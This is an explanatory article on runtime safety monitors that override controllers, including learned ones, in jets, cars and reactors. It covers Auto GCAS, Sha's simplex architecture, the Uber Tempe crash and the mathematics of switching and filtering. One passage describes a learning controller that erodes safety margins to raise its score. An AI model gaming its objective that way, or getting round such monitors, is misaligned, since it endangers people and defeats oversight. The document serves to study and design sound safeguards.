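# Runtime safety override in autonomous control: should safety monitors outrank performance objectives?

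## What it means for a safety monitor to override a controller

In a runtime safety override, one part of an automated machine checks another part's commands before they take effect and replaces any that would break a safety limit. Engineers have built such overrides into fighter jets, road vehicles, spacecraft and robot arms. They disagree about how much authority an override should have, and in particular whether it should always prevail over the controller performing the machine's task.

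*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial, opens with a case from May 2016. Over the Arizona desert, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The turn became a dive, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit called "altitude, altitude" just above 11,000 feet. At 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet, the student's instructor, watching from his own aircraft, radioed him to recover. At about the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service for less than two years, rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up. The jet came out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

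The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016), an article on the cockpit video, reports that the jet dived at 55 degrees and more than 600 knots, and that the recovery began at about 8,700 feet. In *Point of Recovery*, written for the US Air Force's magazine, Brandon Shapiro estimated that the student had less than four seconds to live. The student regained consciousness during the pull-up and added to it himself, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page from Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers.

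### The three parts

The primary controller is the person or system that performs the task. In this case it was the student, and for several seconds nobody was performing it. In other machines it is a conventional algorithm or a learned system. DefenseScoop's *Air Force Test Pilot School* describes how AI agents flew the X-62A VISTA, an experimental US fighter, through 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights. AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (2026) relays a report that AI aboard an experimental jet evaded a simulated missile.

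A safety monitor checks the machine's state, or the commands it is about to receive, against safety limits while the machine runs. On the F-16, the Auto GCAS monitor does this using the jet's position, a model of how the aircraft performs and a terrain map stored on board. When the monitor detects danger, a backup controller takes over and performs a single fixed manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and then pulling up at five times the force of gravity. Engineers can verify this manoeuvre in advance, and pilots recognise it from their own training, though a custom escape for each situation might sometimes work better.

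Hobbs and colleagues use the term runtime assurance for the general method of keeping an unverified controller safe by monitoring it and altering its commands during operation. They note that people in different fields have reinvented this method many times, so "emergency braking", "sandboxing" and "safety filtering" can all refer to much the same thing.

The most important feature of the arrangement is the monitor's position between the primary controller and the machine, where a command has to pass through it before any brake, motor or control surface moves. In the notation of Hobbs and colleagues, the monitoring mechanism takes in the machine's state, x, and the primary controller's desired command, u_des, and outputs the command the machine receives, u_act. It must first keep the machine within its safety limits, and only then keep u_act as close to u_des as those limits allow. Most of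 the time the two commands are identical. When they differ, some designs replace the whole command with a backup controller's, as Auto GCAS does, and others change the original only as much as safety requires.

The monitor works the same way regardless of why the primary controller issued a command. Much of the scheme's appeal is that it can treat a neural network, a tired human and untested code alike, and that engineers can replace the primary controller without verifying the monitor again. But it also adds cost, components that can fail and another target for attackers. Hobbs and colleagues advise against it where a simple controller would meet the requirements, or where engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively. The question of whether a monitor should outrank the controller therefore arises mainly for dangerous machines whose best controller is too complicated to verify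 on its own.

### Warning and acting

The voice in the cockpit and the instructor on the radio were monitors of a kind. Both detected the danger in time, but they could only warn the pilot, who was unconscious.

Before Auto GCAS, the F-16 had six different manual warning systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, yet pilots still flew working aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin cites Air Force statistics that attribute 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the accident record for the Air Force. According to Shapiro, Mapes concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly to miss the ground or could not react at all, not because of combat or mechanical failure. A louder warning might have helped some of the pilots who reacted slowly, but not those who were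 incapacitated.

According to Shapiro, Auto GCAS first prompts the pilot to evade, takes temporary control if the pilot does not respond, and hands the aircraft back once it is on a safe path. Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. Maariv reported on 2 December 2026, in *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*, that Israel's Defence Ministry had signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to fit a system of this kind to its F-16s.

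Mistakes are also more serious when a monitor can act. A false warning briefly distracts the pilot and may reduce their trust in the next one, but a false alarm in a monitor that acts will move the aircraft, possibly at low level or close to another jet. Engineers have to consider both spurious interventions, where the monitor overrides when no violation was coming, and missed interventions, where it fails to override when one was. A monitor that only warns leaves the decision to whoever hears it, so the dispute over authority is about monitors that act.

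### Why an unbroken limit is not the same as safety

If a machine has momentum, a safety monitor has to step in well before the machine reaches a limit, because the machine can't stop instantly.

Take a car heading straight for a wall at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with brakes that can slow it by 6 metres per second every second. The distance it needs to stop is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration:

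v² / 2a = 20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 metres

Suppose the car is 30 metres from the wall. A check of whether it is touching the wall would find no fault, but no controller can now prevent the crash by braking. Full braking would only reduce the impact speed to about 6 metres per second. The car could still stop from 34 metres, although the two positions would look almost the same to an onlooker.

The constraint set is the set of all states in which no safety limit is being broken now. A state of the car is a pair of numbers, its distance d from the wall and its speed v towards it, and the constraint set contains every pair with d of zero or more. The safe set is smaller. It contains only the states from which the available control can keep the machine within its limits for all future time, which for this car means

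d ≥ v² / 2a

In the band of states between the two, d is at least zero but less than v²/2a, so the car has not yet crashed but certainly will. Hobbs and colleagues also use the example of a car and a wall, and label this band "inevitable" collision. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so the band widens from 8.3 metres at 10 metres per second to 33.3 at 20 and 75 at 30.

A useful monitor therefore has to intervene near the edge of the safe set, but early enough to allow for delay. Suppose half a second passes between the monitor detecting the danger and the brakes taking effect. The car travels another 10 metres in that time, so the monitor must trigger 43.3 metres from the wall. If its designers forget the delay and set it to trigger at 33.3 metres, the car hits the wall at about 11 metres per second. Triggering at 80 metres would also be safe, but the monitor would then override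 drivers who were about to brake in time themselves.

The edge of the safe set also depends on the control available. If the backup controller brakes at only 4 metres per second squared, perhaps to spare the passengers, the car needs 50 metres to stop, and a monitor relying on that backup has to act earlier. The Aviationist pointed out in 2016 that the F-16's Auto GCAS cannot move the throttle, so it may be unable to recover a jet that needs less power to pull out. The student's jet was diving in full afterburner. Some dives that an alert pilot could escape by throttling back may therefore be outside the automatic system's safe set.

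In practice, engineers make safety "for all future time" checkable by using a fallback state, a condition the machine can hold indefinitely. A car can stop, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle, and a spacecraft can settle into an orbit that keeps clear of its neighbours. If the monitor can predict that the backup controller will bring the machine to such a state without breaking a limit on the way, it doesn't have to predict any further ahead.

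Auto GCAS makes a more limited prediction of the same general type. It projects the path the jet would follow if the recovery manoeuvre began, adds a buffer, and triggers when that path meets the terrain. A jet diving steeply at high altitude may still be safe because it has plenty of room to pull out. By testing the escape path, the monitor can avoid interrupting a fighter pilot during much alarming but intentional flying.

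Safety is freedom from harm, and it is easy to confuse with reliability and security. Reliability is the ability to perform consistently without errors or failures, so brakes that respond every time are reliable even if the controller always applies them too late. Security is freedom from harm that someone intends, such as harm from an attacker who sends the car false commands.

### Three views and the questions that divide them

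On the final-authority view, an independent safety monitor should always override performance objectives. If another component can overrule the monitor whenever a task seems important enough, the monitor's guarantee holds only until that component makes a mistake. *Non-Bypassable Execution Control in Autonomous Systems*, a 2026 paper by Andreas Blumer deposited in the research repository Zenodo, uses the phrase "runtime safety supremacy."

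The weighing view explicitly trades safety off against performance in one decision procedure, for instance by subtracting points for near misses from the score a learning controller is trained to maximise. Its supporters can point out that risk comes in degrees, while under a strict limit a state just inside it counts as fine and one just outside it as intolerable.

On the limited-authority view, a monitor may override the controller, but only within set limits and subject to interruption. These authority limits might cap how far, how often or for how long the monitor may change the commands. Auto GCAS fits this view better than the final-authority view because the pilot can interrupt its manoeuvre. Auto GCAS is the standard example of successful runtime assurance, but it is therefore weak evidence that monitors should have final authority.

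Much of the disagreement is about four questions, and the car example shows why each matters. One is whether engineers can define a violation precisely. This is easy for a wall at a known distance, but if the road is wet and the brakes manage only 3 metres per second squared, the stopping distance doubles to 66.7 metres and the monitor's threshold is wrong. The case for letting the monitor override the controller weakens as violations become harder to define.

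Overrides can also reduce performance when they aren't needed. Designers can allow for wet roads by having the monitor always assume the worst, but then on dry days it will brake even when drivers have ample room. Advocates of weighing safety against performance think a controller should be able to weigh that loss against the risk the override removes.

An override can itself cause harm. Full braking can keep a car from hitting a wall, but the lorry behind may then run into the car. If this happens often enough, a person or another system needs the power to stop the monitor, which is the main argument for limiting the monitor's authority.

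The last question is whether the monitor is independent of the controller it checks. Suppose both read the same speed sensor, and it shows 15 metres per second when the car is travelling at 20. The controller brakes too late. The monitor uses the same reading, calculates that the car can stop in 18.75 metres, and does not intervene.

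## The case for giving an independent monitor final authority

The case for final authority starts with the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than producing one. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, based an argument on this in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). His favourite example is sorting a list.

### A slow sort that guards a fast one

Suppose a programmer has two sorting programs. One is bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are out of order. It is short enough to prove correct, but it is slow. The other is fast and too complicated to verify. In a 2008 position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains how to use the fast program without trusting it.

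The fast program runs in an isolated compartment and can access the list only through a small verified component, which lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or alter them. When the fast program finishes, the component reads through the list once to check that every item is in order. If the program finishes within a time limit and its result passes the check, the system uses that result. Otherwise, the system uses bubble sort. For a million items, a good fast sort needs roughly 20 million comparisons and bubble sort about 500 billion, while the check needs a million.

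The output is therefore always correct, and the fast program can at worst cause a delay. Sha points out that the proof would still hold if a human did the sorting. But the proof depends on the check being compulsory. If the fast program could skip it when time was short, the system would be no more trustworthy than the fast program.

Commands to a machine are harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether a particular steering command is the right one. Sha therefore checks only whether a simple backup controller could still stabilise the machine after it carried out the command. The monitor rejects any command that might make this impossible and allows all others. In this design, which Sha calls the simplex architecture, the backup controller takes over completely when the monitor finds danger.

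Sha's example from aviation is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller was new and sophisticated. Its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. While the normal controller is in use, the 777 should stay within the range of flight that the older laws can stabilise. Sha applies the same reasoning to people. Some hospital pumps let patients in severe pain press a button for more morphine, and these pumps must be safe however often the button is pressed.

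Engineers must still show that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component, that the simple component always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite the faults it is designed to tolerate.

### Spending a fixed budget on simplicity

A more familiar way to make software reliable is to write several versions and let them vote. In the University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides that draws on Sha's own, the comparison between voting and a simple backup starts from some observations about software projects. Complex software is harder to make reliable, the last few bugs are much harder to find than the first, and every budget is finite. One formula that fits these observations is

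R = exp(−kCt/E)

where R is the probability of running for a time t without failure, C is the software's complexity, E is the effort spent on developing it, and k is a constant. Doubling the complexity doubles the failure rate, and doubling the effort halves it.

Take a complex controller for which kCt/E is 0.1. Its reliability is exp(−0.1), or 0.905. If the team writes three versions instead, each gets a third of the effort. The exponent for each version rises to 0.3, and its reliability, r, falls to 0.741. A majority vote succeeds if at least two versions work, for which the University of Illinois slides give the formula

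r³ + 3r²(1 − r) = 0.833

So the vote does worse than one carefully built controller. Now suppose the team splits its effort equally between the complex controller and a backup that is a tenth as complex. The complex controller's reliability falls to exp(−0.2), or 0.819, but the backup's is exp(−0.02), or 0.980. The pair fails only if both fail:

1 − (1 − 0.819)(1 − 0.980) = 0.996

| Arrangement, with the same total effort | Reliability | Chance of failure |
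|---|---|---|
| One complex controller | 0.905 | 9.5% |
| Three complex versions with majority voting | 0.833 | 16.7% |
| Complex controller with an equally complex backup | 0.967 | 3.3% |
| Complex controller with a backup a tenth as complex | 0.996 | 0.4% |

The results for both backups assume that the two controllers fail independently and that switching is perfect, meaning the system always detects a failing primary controller and hands over in time. Even a backup as complex as the primary controller lowers the chance of failure from 9.5 to 3.3 percent, so perfect switching accounts for about two thirds of the total improvement and the backup's simplicity for the rest. If the switch missed one in ten of the primary controller's failures, the reliability of the pair with the simple backup would fall to 0.979. If it missed slightly more than half, the pair would do no better than the single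 controller.

The figure for voting also assumes independent failures, which favors voting, since programmers working separately can make the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on autonomous systems, notes that correlated faults and design faults are common in learned components and that ordinary redundancy protects poorly against them. Airbus, however, has used independently developed versions of software in its flight-control computers, apparently with success. The formula is also a way to reason about budgets, not a measurement of real projects, and other formulas would fit the same observations. The model makes it plausible that effort goes further on a component that only has to keep the machine safe, but it provides little evidence about how well real switches work.

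### Updating the controller without repeating the proof

Sha's earlier work on the simplex architecture had a more practical motive. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had found a way to improve the yield and quality of its product. The improvement worked in a pilot plant and needed only simple software changes, but the line manager did not want it. The technician who wrote the control code had left, and the last attempt to modify the code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

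Voting doesn't help this manager because of what Sha and his co-authors call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the voting computers, the rest outvote the upgraded ones. If they upgrade a majority and the new software has a bug, the whole system fails. With a monitor and a trusted backup, engineers can install the new software immediately and fall back on the old version if the new one malfunctions.

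The safety proof covers every command the primary controller could send, so engineers do not have to repeat it when they change that controller. This is more valuable for learned controllers, which developers may retrain often and can't easily inspect. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies the method to systems with deep-learning components, and *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) mentions extensions to "black-box" controllers, whose internal workings are unknown.

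The Robotarium, a laboratory that Hobbs and colleagues describe in their tutorial, is an extreme example of giving a safety monitor final authority. Anyone can upload code over the internet to drive a group of small wheeled robots around its arena. Verifying every visitor's code in advance would be too slow, so the operators rely on a safety filter that alters commands just enough to prevent collisions. If visitors could switch the filter off, the operators would have to check their code first.

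However, the proof no longer holds if the machine itself changes, because it depends on a model of how the machine moves. A heavier load or worn brakes will change a car's stopping distance even if the controller stays the same, and engineers then have to work out the safe set again.

### Failures too rare to find by testing

In commercial aviation, developers must show that the most serious failures are "extremely improbable", which Hobbs and colleagues give as one in a billion flight hours. No practical amount of testing can show this directly. If failures happen at random and at a constant rate, it takes about three billion hours without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a billion hours. A thousand machines running day and night would need more than 340 years, and a change to the software could mean starting the test again.

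A monitor makes the problem more manageable. Suppose the primary controller issues a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor misses one dangerous command in 100,000. If these failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through once in a billion hours. To reach the same 95 percent confidence, engineers need about 30,000 failure-free hours for the primary controller and about 300,000 successful trials of the monitor, many of which they can run in simulation. But if the same fault can cause the controller to issue a dangerous command and the monitor to miss it, engineers can't multiply the two rates.

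Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, calls this division of labour doer/checker. In a car, the doer might be a learned system that plans a path through traffic, and the checker a simpler program that tests whether the path stays clear of obstacles. Engineers build the checker to the strictest safety standard and can hold the doer to a lower one. If the checker rejects the path, the car falls back on something simpler, such as pulling over. Sha describes a similar division in airliners. A flight guidance system that engineers can certify only to Level C steers an autopilot that meets Level A, the highest level for safety-critical software.

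Separating the doer from the checker saves certification effort only if the doer cannot overrule the checker. If it can, a fault in the doer can defeat the checker, and certifiers have to examine both to the strictest standard. For certifiers, this is probably the most persuasive argument for giving the checker final authority, since any exception for important tasks would bring back the verification problem the checker was meant to avoid.

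### Optimisers and safety margins

Supporters of final authority also worry that optimisation erodes safety margins. Stopping ten metres short of a wall takes longer than stopping two metres short, and on nearly every trip the extra eight metres make no difference. A controller that learns from its score will therefore tend to stop closer to the wall.

Suppose developers train a delivery vehicle with one point for each second it saves and a penalty of 10,000 points for a collision. Braking later saves two seconds per trip but raises the chance of a collision by one in 10,000. On average, this gains two points per trip and loses one, so training encourages it, and it causes an average of one extra collision every 10,000 trips. The developers could raise the penalty to 30,000 points. Training would then discourage this tactic, but it would still encourage one that saved four seconds for the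 same risk.

Hobbs and colleagues make a related criticism of reward shaping, the practice of including safety in a learning system's score. They say that safety is hard to weight properly and that even a well-shaped score does not guarantee safety in operation. A separate monitor with a fixed limit prevents the system from exceeding that level of risk to gain speed, however large the gain.

Whoever sets the limit still has to trade safety against performance. A monitor that triggers 43 metres from a wall gives up less performance than one that triggers at 80. Supporters of final authority can accept this. They want people to make the trade-off in advance, when they have time to examine it, rather than leave it to a controller that gains from a looser limit.

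### Rules that separate protection from control

Several industries have written parts of this view into their rules. The oldest example here is General Design Criterion 24, which US regulators adopted for nuclear power plants in 1971. A reactor's control systems run it from day to day, and its protection system shuts it down in an emergency. Under the criterion, designers must separate the two so that if any control component fails, or any shared component fails or is out of service, the remaining equipment still meets every requirement for protection. Designers may connect the two systems only in ways that do not significantly impair safety.

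IEEE 603, an engineering standard for nuclear safety systems, requires a protective action to run to completion once it has started, and the system returns to normal only after a deliberate action by an operator. The control system therefore can't stop a shutdown partway through, even if conditions seem to be improving. US nuclear regulators wrote the 1991 edition into their regulations, and IEEE has since revised the standard, including in 2018. The protection system's final authority has exceptions, because the standard lets operators bypass protective functions under set conditions, for example during maintenance.

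Refineries and chemical plants follow the international standard IEC 61511 (second edition 2016, amended 2017). It lets designers either build the ordinary control system to the standard's own safety requirements or keep it separate and independent enough that it cannot compromise the safety system. Meeting those requirements throughout a large control system is expensive, so designers have a strong reason to choose separation.

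*Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* disputes the common belief that dividing software into modules makes it less complex, and distinguishes the complexity of a program from that of the problem it solves. This distinction helps explain the rules, because a separate shutdown system doesn't have to run the plant and so has an easier problem to solve.

The newer rules deal with software that engineers cannot fully verify. ASTM F3269, first published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft, describes how to use runtime assurance to limit the behaviour of complex functions. A 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems in general. The standard is voluntary unless a regulator or contract requires it.

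The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, sets requirements for control systems with "self-evolving behaviour or logic". Such a system must not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe. The regulation does not require a separate monitor, although a monitor is an obvious way to meet these requirements.

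The nuclear and process-industry rules reflect decades of experience with dangerous equipment, which supports giving the monitor final authority. But they apply to plants with a well-understood shutdown procedure. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent, so these rules are weaker evidence about machines that cannot simply stop.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that Uber's engineers had restricted emergency braking by building a one-second delay into the software's emergency response and setting the car's factory-fitted automatic braking to switch off whenever the software was driving.

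The software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the SUV was travelling at 44 mph. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the SUV's path. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt increase in braking. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it verified the hazard or the human operator took over, and it did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told the investigators it was worried that false alarms could cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres.

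After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision entirely within its braking limits. It was not designed to brake hard to make a collision less severe. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

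The SUV was about 22 metres away when the delay began. If it had braked at a constant 7 metres per second squared from that moment, it would still have hit her, but at roughly 17 mph. This estimate assumes the brakes reach full force at once, more abruptly than Uber's software allowed.

The factory system was much closer to an independent monitor, since Volvo had developed it separately and it had its own radar and camera. Uber and Volvo gave two reasons for disabling it. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and the car's brake module had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. The engineers turned off the factory system instead of deciding which system should have priority.

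Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17, because the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The SUV was also travelling at about 43 mph in the last seconds, the highest speed at which the system's pedestrian braking was meant to work. However, when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy, a standard Volvo of the same model either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

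The NTSB attributed the crash primarily to the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors. It also concluded that disabling the factory system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection. The agency accepted that the delay, which briefly suppressed any manoeuvre, might be technically reasonable in developmental software, where engineers expect false alarms, but criticised combining it with a design that did not brake once a collision was unavoidable.

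When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had moved its radars to another frequency and kept Volvo's automatic braking on. It also let its own software brake to soften a collision and phased out the delay.

The crash is strong evidence against disabling an independent monitor to simplify the operation of a primary controller, but weaker evidence for giving every monitor instant and final authority. Uber's own emergency response relied on the same perception software that had misclassified the woman, and removing the delay would have given it only 1.2 seconds to act.

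### When to leave the monitor out

Supporters of runtime assurance don't recommend it for every machine. Hobbs and colleagues advise against it where a simple or exhaustively verified controller would do, or where conventional testing gives enough confidence in the primary controller. They also tell designers to ask whether the machine is critical to safety or to its mission, because a monitor may needlessly complicate a machine that is neither.

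Even where a monitor is appropriate, they see it as a way to increase confidence in safety and still expect designers to have some confidence in the primary controller. The billion-hour calculation assumes that the primary controller issues a dangerous command only once in 10,000 hours. If it issued one every hour, the same monitor would let one through about every 100,000 hours, or roughly once in 11 years of continuous operation.

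## How a monitor takes control: switching and filtering

A monitor that rejects a command can either switch to a backup controller or act as a safety filter and adjust the command. Switching usually lets the monitor wait longer before intervening, but filtering is a gentler intervention.

Hobbs and colleagues compare the two methods on a machine simple enough to work through by hand. It moves along a straight line towards an obstacle at x = 0. Its position x is negative, so at x = −1 it is one metre short of the obstacle, and a positive speed v means that it is approaching. The command is an acceleration u between −1 (full braking) and +1, in metres per second squared. The machine's stopping distance is v²/2, so while it is approaching it is in the safe set if

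h = −2x − v² ≥ 0

This is the same rule as for the car and the wall, with a maximum deceleration of 1. Half of h is the distance that would be left if the machine braked fully from now on. When h is zero, the machine can only just stop in time.

### Switching to a backup controller

In the simplex architecture, the monitor runs a check at every control step, in this example ten times a second. It predicts the machine's state one step later from the current state and the primary controller's desired command. It then tests whether the backup controller could still keep the machine safe from there. If so, the monitor passes the desired command through; otherwise it sends the backup controller's command, in this case full braking.

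Switching provably keeps the machine in the safe set if it starts there and the monitor's predictions are right. Suppose the machine is in the safe set now. If the monitor passes the command, the next state is also in the set, because the monitor has just checked it. If the monitor rejects the command, the backup controller keeps the machine in the set, because engineers chose the set to have that property. The same reasoning applies at every later step, whatever commands the primary controller sends.

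Suppose the machine starts from rest at x = −1.75 and a faulty primary controller commands full acceleration throughout. After t seconds, its speed is t and its position is −1.75 + t²/2, so h is 3.5 − 2t². This reaches zero after 1.32 seconds, when x = −0.875 and v = 1.32. The machine is then halfway to the obstacle and needs all of the remaining distance to stop.

A monitor that checks ten times a second cannot act at exactly that moment. After 1.3 seconds the machine is still in the safe set, at x = −0.905, but another step of full acceleration would reduce h to −0.42. The monitor therefore rejects the command and brakes, and the machine stops 6 centimetres short of the obstacle. If the monitor tested only the current state, it would not start braking until 1.4 seconds, when the machine would need 21 centimetres more to stop than it had left.

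Predicting one step ahead does not help with a delay missing from the model. Suppose the monitor switches at the last safe moment, x = −0.875, but the machine accelerates for another 0.1 seconds before the brakes respond. Its speed rises to 1.42, and it would overshoot by about 27 centimetres. Half of the overshoot comes from the extra distance covered during the delay, and half from the longer stopping distance at the higher speed. To allow for the delay, the monitor has to switch at about x = −1.00. Engineers can build in this margin by giving the monitor a slightly smaller set than the true safe set. Hobbs and colleagues also recommend a backup controller that brings the machine back into the smaller set if a disturbance pushes it out.

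Their tutorial prints the inequality the wrong way round in two activation conditions, equations 23 and 24. As printed, equation 23 turns the backup controller on when h is above a small margin, so the controller would brake a machine that is far from danger and release one that is close to it. The backup controller should take over when h falls below the margin. Equation 24 lists the requirements for a safe simulated recovery, but the backup controller should take over when any of them fails. The tutorial's step-by-step algorithms use the correct logic.

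The backup controller in this example can only brake, so it cannot perform the machine's task. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for machines with learned controllers, calls this asymmetry fundamental to the simplex architecture.

### Computing the safe set or simulating the recovery

For this machine, one formula describes the whole safe set. When engineers can find such a formula in advance, the monitor has very little to calculate in operation. They can, for example, look for a barrier certificate, a function that proves the machine can't cross a certain boundary while the backup controller is in charge. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) derives switching conditions that take little computation from such a certificate and tests them on a simulated microgrid,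 a small electricity network with several types of energy source. The primary controller was a neural network. The monitor kept the grid within its limits even when an attacker tampered with the neural network's inputs, and it switched only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable.

These calculations often become impractical for complicated machines. They also tend to produce a set smaller than the true safe set, so the monitor intervenes earlier than it needs to. The alternative is to simulate the recovery while the machine is running, as Auto GCAS does. At each step in the example, the monitor would simulate full braking until the machine stopped and check that x was still not positive.

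The simulation has to be long enough for the machine to reach the fallback state. If the monitor simulated only one second of braking, it could not approve any speed above 1 metre per second, because a faster machine would still be moving when the simulation ended. The machine would be safe but needlessly slow, even if the obstacle were a kilometre away. A longer simulation avoids this but takes more computing, and its predictions are more sensitive to noise. Engineers can shorten the simulation by working out a larger set of acceptable end states beforehand.

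Simulated recoveries are also easier to adapt when the machine changes. If it carries a heavier load, engineers only have to change the mass in the simulation. Hobbs and colleagues found that the two versions of the switch behaved almost identically on the machine in the example, so the choice between them depends mainly on what engineers can compute.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a particularly rigorous way to compute a safe set in advance. Kim, Sharpless and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability Barrier Networks*, start with a function l that is negative when the machine has failed, such as its distance from an obstacle minus the smallest distance allowed. For each state, the method finds the sequence of commands that keeps the lowest value of l as high as possible. That lowest value is V, and the state is safe if V is positive. In the example, l is −x and the best response is full braking,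 so for an approaching machine V equals h/2. The calculation also yields the best command in every state, which gives engineers a backup controller. However, the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the machine. A grid with 100 points for each variable has 10,000 points for position and speed, but a billion billion for nine variables.

Kim and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate V for three vehicles that had to avoid one another, a problem with nine variables. In one set of simulations, their network wrongly classed 1.4 percent of the test cases as safe, compared with 28.2 percent for an earlier type of learned safety function. Adding a statistical margin eliminated these errors, but the network then wrongly classed 12 percent of cases as unsafe. The margin also provides only a probability that the learned set is right, so a monitor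 that uses it lacks the simple proof behind the original switch.

### Giving control back

An unlatched monitor returns control to the primary controller as soon as the danger condition clears. A latched monitor keeps the backup controller in charge until the machine meets a separate release condition. Auto GCAS, for example, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a path clear of the ground, and other systems need a person to supervise the reset. In the original simplex architecture, the primary controller stayed disabled until someone turned it back on (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019, *Neural Simplex Architecture*).

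The example shows why returning control immediately can be a bad idea. The monitor starts braking at 1.3 seconds and continues until the machine has slowed to 0.2 metres per second, 8 centimetres from the obstacle. One step of full acceleration is then safe, so the monitor returns control. The primary controller accelerates for one step before the monitor takes over again. Within half a second, the machine settles into a cycle of two steps of full acceleration and two of full braking, which continues as long as the primary controller commands acceleration.

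Engineers call these rapid changes chattering. The machine never hits the obstacle, but chattering can wear out its actuators, interrupt other equipment and make the ride unpleasant for passengers.

The usual remedy is to make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it. Phan and colleagues simulated a small rover with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second. At that speed, its monitor takes over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. This allows 0.2 metres for braking, 0.2 metres of clearance and 1 centimetre for gaps between the sensors. The monitor returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which guarantees at least four steps before it intervenes again. For other machines, Phan and colleagues simulate the primary controller's next few steps and return control only if none of them would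 trigger the monitor.

The rule for when to return control does not affect the safety proof, because the monitor still checks every command afterward. Designers can therefore choose the rule for smoothness and performance, although a very cautious rule keeps the machine under its less capable controller for longer.

### Changing the command as little as possible

A filter avoids the sudden handover. At every step, it looks for the command closest to the desired one that still meets a safety condition. The condition usually comes from a control barrier function, a quantity such as h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter requires

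dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

where α is a function that the designers choose. It is zero when h is zero, and it increases with h.

This condition limits how quickly the machine can use up its safety margin. When the machine is far from the edge of the safe set, h is large and can fall quickly, but α(h) is zero at the edge, so h cannot fall any further and the machine stays in the set. If the designers choose α(h) = h, the machine can lose at most about 63 percent of its remaining margin in any second.

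In the example, position changes at rate v and speed at rate u, so dh/dt is −2v(1 + u). While the machine is approaching the obstacle, the condition becomes

u ≤ α(h)/(2v) − 1

At x = −1 and v = 1, h is 1. With α(h) = h, the filter allows an acceleration of at most −0.5. If the primary controller commands full acceleration (+1), the filter sends −0.5, or half braking, instead. With α(h) = 4h, the limit is +1 and the filter passes the command unchanged. A switch would not act yet either, since another step of full acceleration would leave h at 0.58.

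The table shows where each monitor would first intervene if the machine accelerated fully from rest at x = −1.75 and the monitor checked it continuously.

| Monitor | Position | Speed | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter with α(h) = h | −1.53 | 0.66 | Gradually reduces acceleration |
| Filter with α(h) = 4h | −1.15 | 1.10 | Gradually reduces acceleration |
| Switch to backup controller | −0.875 | 1.32 | Full braking |

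With either filter, the machine eventually approaches the obstacle more and more slowly, and the command settles near zero instead of chattering. But the machine also slows down somewhat much earlier. A steeper α delays the intervention but makes it more abrupt.

All three monitors keep the machine away from the obstacle if the model is right, so the choice among them, like the choice of α, depends on performance and comfort.

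### When no command satisfies the filter

For many machines, including this one, finding the closest safe command is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can usually solve quickly. But sometimes the program is infeasible, meaning no available command meets every condition.

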